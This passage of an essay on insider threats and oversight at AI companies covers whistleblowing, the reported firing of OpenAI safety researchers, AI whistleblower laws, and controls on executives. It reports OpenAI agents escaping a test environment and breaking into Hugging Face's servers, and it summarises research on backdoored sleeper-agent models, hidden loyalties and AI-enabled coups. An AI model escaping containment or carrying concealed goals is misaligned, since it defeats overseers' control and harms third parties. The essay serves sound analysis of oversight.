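The reply applies to fewer people than it might seem, however. Under RAND's SL3 caps, only a few dozen people could copy the weights or work with them directly. Most other employees never needed to do either, so taking away permissions they don't use should cause little resentment. Everyday use of the strongest models is harder to decide on, because most researchers want it. A company can often limit the harm without shutting people out, for example by letting them use a model with a small quota of agents.

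The timing of the limits also matters. People who know before accepting a job that they will face repeated screening and work only in a locked room can agree to those conditions or choose another job, but someone who loses access overnight after working freely for five years never agreed to them. A company that expects to need strict limits in two years should therefore tell new employees now, and should offer current staff in the affected roles a comparable job elsewhere in the company before the limits take effect.

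## Dissent, whistleblowing and the people at the top

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, photographed internal research on her computer screen and gave it to US regulators, Congress and the press. She believed the company was hiding harm its products caused. The couple accused of stealing processor secrets allegedly photographed screens too, so nobody could have distinguished her whistleblowing from the alleged theft using security camera footage.

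Controls on insiders mostly make information harder to collect and take out of the company, so they also make it harder to gather evidence of wrongdoing. Under a strict need-to-know rule, an engineer who suspects a colleague rigged a safety test may be unable to open the results. If the engineer tries, the company can see the attempt in its logs.

### Telling a whistleblower from a thief

A thief takes information for personal gain or for a rival or government, while a whistleblower wants someone to stop a wrong or a danger. Purpose is the most important moral difference between them, but it is hard to check. Ding told Google's investigator that he had kept the files as evidence of his own work, and an honest employee might say the same.

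The recipient and the amount of material are easier to observe. A regulator or board member can act on a warning but has little use for a training method, while the reverse is true of a competitor. A whistleblower also needs only enough material to show the problem. Three pages about a falsified test sent to California's attorney general look very different from 1,000 files sent to a personal account.

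A leaker can show some signs of being a whistleblower and lack others. Chelsea Manning said she wanted a public debate about America's wars, but she gave WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of documents, far more than she could have read. A company could make bulk copying less necessary by letting staff mark a document for preservation in a system that managers can't see or edit. A regulator could later request the document by its number, so the employee wouldn't have to take it out of the building.

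Staff can also object in public without revealing anything confidential. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, writing that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. *Import AI 467* (Clark) describes "Pacing the Frontier", a statement in which about 1,337 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support work on ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive also signed it, so Anthropic staff probably took little risk by signing. Outsiders learn from such protests that insiders are worried, but get no evidence to judge whether the worry is justified.

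### The dismissals at OpenAI

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the newspaper linked the dismissals to allegations that they had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Information Age's *OpenAI researchers fired after sharing ‘sensitive’ safety data* (2026) cites a BBC report that some of the information was an external organisation's analysis of OpenAI's models.

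Two of the three had worked on a sensitive investigation. In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR, the nonprofit evaluator, to audit the incident independently. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company and that Balesni also worked on the investigation.

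The researchers replied on 8 October with an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, gives a separate explanation for each person. The details below come from them and from Forlini's article.

| Researcher | Their account | Records that could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | OpenAI told him, verbally, that it fired him for the way he communicated with METR. He says that talking to METR was his job. | His messages, and the rules in force when he sent them |
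| Wang | OpenAI told her she had accessed an executive's email. She says she had that access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and reported opening a sensitive email by mistake within minutes. | Her request to IT, the mailbox logs and her message to the executive |
| Balesni | He was working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. He says that he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. | The documents he shared, and what managers and directors had agreed to |

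"Monitorable" here means that people can follow what a model is doing, largely by reading the reasoning it writes out as it works. On 1 September The Information had published an article about a technique in OpenAI's Astra model that raised concerns about monitorability. The three deny that they were its source, and say the article damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. They also mention a rumour about a shared board-level memo, which they say OpenAI never raised with them.

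OpenAI says it found a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo it gave to TechCrunch, the company praised the researchers' work and denied firing them for raising concerns. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI did not directly answer when TechCrunch asked which policies the researchers had broken. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports Balesni's view that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

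The main facts in dispute are what the researchers shared, whether anyone had authorised them to share it, and whether OpenAI would have treated other staff the same way. Korbak and colleagues say the company was still writing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while the work was under way. If so, someone could have acted in good faith and still broken a rule, particularly one that other staff had been ignoring. But the researchers have an interest in describing their conduct favourably, and OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without revealing the same secrets again.

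Wang's case should be the easiest to settle, because it depends on whether a dated IT request exists. If her account is right, the case is also an example of ordinary privilege creep. An email permission that expired when the recruiting ended would have protected both her and the executive.

An outside reviewer could examine all the records in confidence and publish a conclusion. By 11 October, Bot Mutiny had found no report that anyone had done this. Until somebody does, OpenAI's remaining researchers have to guess which contacts with outsiders could get them fired, and the cautious ones may avoid contacts that the company wants them to have. The letter asks OpenAI to write down how staff may work with external safety organisations. The internal memo says OpenAI agrees with the letter's recommendations.

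### What the law protects

Korbak, Wang and Balesni describe their outside contacts as part of their work, and whistleblower laws would probably have given those contacts little protection. Most such laws cover only particular kinds of information sent to particular recipients, and those recipients rarely include a private evaluator such as METR.

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a second gap. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law, but much of what worries AI researchers isn't illegal yet. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, with little help from the law. That June he and 12 other current and former AI company staff published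 a letter about such agreements. They wrote that without effective government oversight of AI companies, employees were "among the few people who can hold them accountable" (South China Morning Post, *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*).

California and the EU have since added protections for AI workers, and members of Congress have proposed a federal law.

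| | California's SB 53 | EU whistleblower directive | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants, among others | Employees and independent contractors |
| What they may report | Specific and substantial dangers from catastrophic risk, or breaches of the act | Breaches of the EU's AI Act | Security failures, violations of federal law, and serious dangers to the public |
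| Protected channels | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and certain colleagues who can investigate | The company, public authorities and, in limited cases, the public | The company, federal authorities and Congress |
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Has covered the AI Act since August 2026 | Not law |

SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a danger such as help with biological weapons or a model escaping its developer's control. An employee who sues for retaliation must show that their report contributed to the employer's decision to punish them. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. Large developers must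 also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

SB 53 leaves out most of the people who run research at an AI company. A safety researcher is clearly covered, but an engineer who maintains the training cluster may not be, even though that engineer is more likely to notice a secret training run. Contractors are not covered. They can rely on older laws, which mostly protect reports of illegal conduct. If OpenAI had punished the three researchers for warnings they gave their managers, the act might well apply. It wouldn't protect a message to METR or a post on X.

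The EU directive covers more kinds of worker and lets them report directly to a public authority. They can go to the press if the authority takes no proper action within three months (six in some cases), or if the danger is imminent. But the report has to concern a breach of EU law, and a researcher in San Francisco may struggle to enforce European employment protections against an American employer.

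Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with bipartisan support. It would let a worker complain to the Department of Labor and, if the department was slow, sue in federal court for reinstatement and double back pay. The bill is unusual in protecting people who report that a company's technology could be stolen, so it would help the company's security as well as its critics. Congress had not passed it by August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues urged members to strengthen the proposals. If Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

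Broader federal bills have also stalled. A July House bill would require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A draft from Senate negotiators would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Depending on its final wording, the draft could remove the protections in SB 53 without replacing them.

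The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 separates whistleblowers from thieves by who receives a trade secret and why. Someone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, only to report a suspected violation of law, can't be held liable for that disclosure under trade secret law. The act doesn't stop an employer from firing them, though, and it doesn't cover reports of dangers that break no law.

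Even under a good law, an employee may be unable to show why they were fired. Sayidali and colleagues describe an executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Whichever account is true, colleagues who watch a case like this can't tell whether it is safe to speak up.

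### Leaders who need fewer people

The letter from the three researchers ends by quoting "OpenAI is nothing without its people", which employees had posted in November 2023 after the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he came back, and he returned within five days. They could overrule the board because OpenAI couldn't operate without them. They used this power to bring back a leader, but they could also have used it to oppose one.

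Employees have less power to withhold work as AI agents take over more of it. Leaders also have, or can get, wider access than anyone else. They decide who belongs in each access tier, approve exceptions, divide up the compute and appoint the people who read the logs. Even if a custodian is supposed to refuse improper requests from the chief executive, the chief executive can usually replace the custodian.

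Forethought's 2025 report on AI-enabled coups warns of the loyal AI workforce and the secret loyalties described earlier. A secret loyalty could persist after a government or other companies adopted the model. The report adds that a few people could keep the strongest capabilities to themselves, for example in hacking or military planning, so that nobody else could resist them. Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research warned the same month that a company could accumulate this kind of power through internal deployment before outsiders noticed.

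Some evidence suggests that hidden loyalties would be hard to remove. In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. A loyalty to one person would be more complicated than a reaction to a date, because it would have to work in situations its designer never tested and remain undetected in ordinary use.

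The unreliability of current models is one of the better objections to the argument that a company's leader could use them to stage a coup. A company that can't reliably make its models follow official instructions can't count on them to follow secret ones, so a leader who planned a coup with them would be taking a huge risk. The leader would also face rival companies with similar models and a government with an army. These obstacles make such a coup seem unlikely with current systems, but they would matter less if models became much more reliable or if one company got far ahead of the others.

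Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in early 2025 that people could gradually lose influence without anyone plotting to take it, because companies and states would no longer depend on their work. If they are right, catching disloyal leaders would solve only part of the problem.

Anthropic has partly accepted the argument about leaders, both in its rules for Claude and in its 2026 policy on insiders, but outsiders can't easily test either commitment.

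Smaller abuses are more likely than a coup and much easier to carry out. An executive who wants an early release could have agents rerun a safety test until it passes, or move a project to a cluster where few people can see it. The executive might believe that delaying the release would be pointless. Only the people who knew about the original results could object.

### How many witnesses are enough

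Suppose each person who sees a serious abuse independently has a 5% chance of reporting it. With 50 witnesses, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. With five witnesses, it is 23%. A company that restricts access to prevent theft may therefore also protect its leaders from exposure.

The smaller group still makes theft less likely. At the 0.1% chance of betrayal used earlier, cutting access from 50 people to five prevents 0.045 betrayals on average. It also raises the chance that an abuse goes unreported from 8% to 77%, or by about 0.70. If a betrayal and an unreported abuse do equal harm, and a report always stops the abuse, the two effects balance when

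chance of an abuse = 0.045 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 6.4%

The group of five is safer if the chance of abuse is below 6.4%. If the abuse would do ten times as much harm as a betrayal, as secretly corrupting the next model might, the threshold falls to 0.64%. Nobody knows the real chance, but it is hard to be confident that it is below 0.64% for every AI company.

Witnesses also influence each other. Employees who hold shares in a company about to go public could all lose money from a scandal, and a dismissal can frighten all of them at once. Suppose each witness has a 9.5% chance of reporting half the time, when the mood is open, and a 0.5% chance the other half, when people are afraid. The average chance is still 5%.

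| Chance that each witness reports | At least one report from 50 | At least one report from 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Always 5%, independently | 92% | 23% |
| 9.5% half the time, 0.5% half the time | 61% | 21% |
| Always 0.5% | 22% | 2.5% |

Fear most weakens the protection that a large group was supposed to give. If everyone is afraid, 50 witnesses are no more likely to produce a report than five who feel free to speak. To restore the 92% chance that at least one person reports with only five witnesses, a company would have to raise each one's chance of reporting to about 40%, which seems too much to expect from a hotline and a promise not to retaliate.

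A better solution is to let more people see changes to a training run than can make them. For example, five people could have permission to change the run while 50 can read the record of every change. The 45 extra readers might leak what they learn, but they couldn't copy the weights or alter the model. They should include people outside the project, who have less to lose if it stops.

### Checks that leaders can't switch off

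A company can require two people to approve actions such as copying weights or changing a model's final training, with no exception for the chief executive. The second approver needs some independence for this to work. If the chief executive can dismiss that person and appoint a friend, the rule would delay an abuse by only a few hours. The board could instead appoint the approver, and only the board could remove them.

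Logs need similar protection. One method is to store a hash with each entry, which is a short code calculated from that entry and the previous entry's hash. If someone changes an old entry, its hash and all later hashes no longer match. A leader with full control of the system could recalculate them all, so the company should send the latest hash to an outside auditor every hour. The auditor can then detect tampering without reading any secrets in the log.

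A hash reveals changes to a record, but not actions that nobody recorded. A leader could order staff to run a project on machines with the logging switched off. To catch this, an auditor could compare the chip-hours in the logs with the total the data centre used. The comparison would miss a small project, but training a large model takes too much compute to hide easily.

Outside auditors can also examine the models. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes an exercise in which one group at Anthropic trained a model with a concealed goal and four other teams tried to identify the goal. The three teams that could study the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, failed. One exercise with four teams is limited evidence, but it suggests that an auditor with only a customer's access may miss a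 hidden loyalty.

Companies decide how much access their auditors get. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* says that outside teams apply their own methods to early versions of its models, and on 12 September 2026 Altman promised independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. Three days earlier, Senator Blumenthal (2026) had written to him about reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing of its agents' misconduct. Korbak and colleagues fear that the company will use their dismissal as a reason to give METR less access or end the work. An auditor whom a company can drop at any time has a reason to soften its criticism. Auditors with employee-like access are also insiders, so they need vetting and limits too.

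A board committee can protect the auditors and the second approver only if it can stand up to the chief executive. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in 2023, but he returned within days. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the shareholder votes, so he can replace the directors who would oversee him. A committee also depends on information from staff, who should be able to reach it without going through management. It should learn of any plan to dismiss someone who has recently contacted it.

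Regulators are harder for a leader to replace. Delaney and colleagues explain that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to report on risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. SB 53 gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and 24 hours if someone may soon die or be badly hurt. Delaney and colleagues recommend putting insider threat details in a confidential annex, because a public version could help a malicious employee.

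These reports would make staff channels more useful. If a company tells a regulator that 50 people can access its weights and an employee says the number is 300, the regulator knows what to ask for, whereas without the report it would have only the employee's accusation. However, the two state laws set no minimum standard for a company's safeguards. They require the company to describe a plan and follow it, so an employee may find that a dangerous practice is allowed because the company never promised to avoid it.

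### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed a two-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies should set up around their frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment.
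2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these groups and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The fourth layer could constrain leaders, because auditors would report to directors as well as to the executives whose work they examine. But the accord mainly addresses models that misbehave, for example by hacking other organisations' systems. As Mascellino describes them, the four layers include no protection for whistleblowers, no limits on executives' own access and no way for staff to reach a regulator. They also do not specify who chooses the auditor or how much the auditor may see.

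The accord has no enforcement mechanism and creates no new regulatory requirements, though it says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. A signatory that ignored it would risk embarrassment, and perhaps pressure from a White House that can hurt its business in other ways.

California may be able to enforce parts of the accord indirectly. If a company wrote the accord's audits and board committee into the safety plan it publishes under SB 53, skipping them could violate state law, and the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. But a company could avoid that risk by leaving them out of the plan, and a $1 million penalty would be small for any of the six companies.
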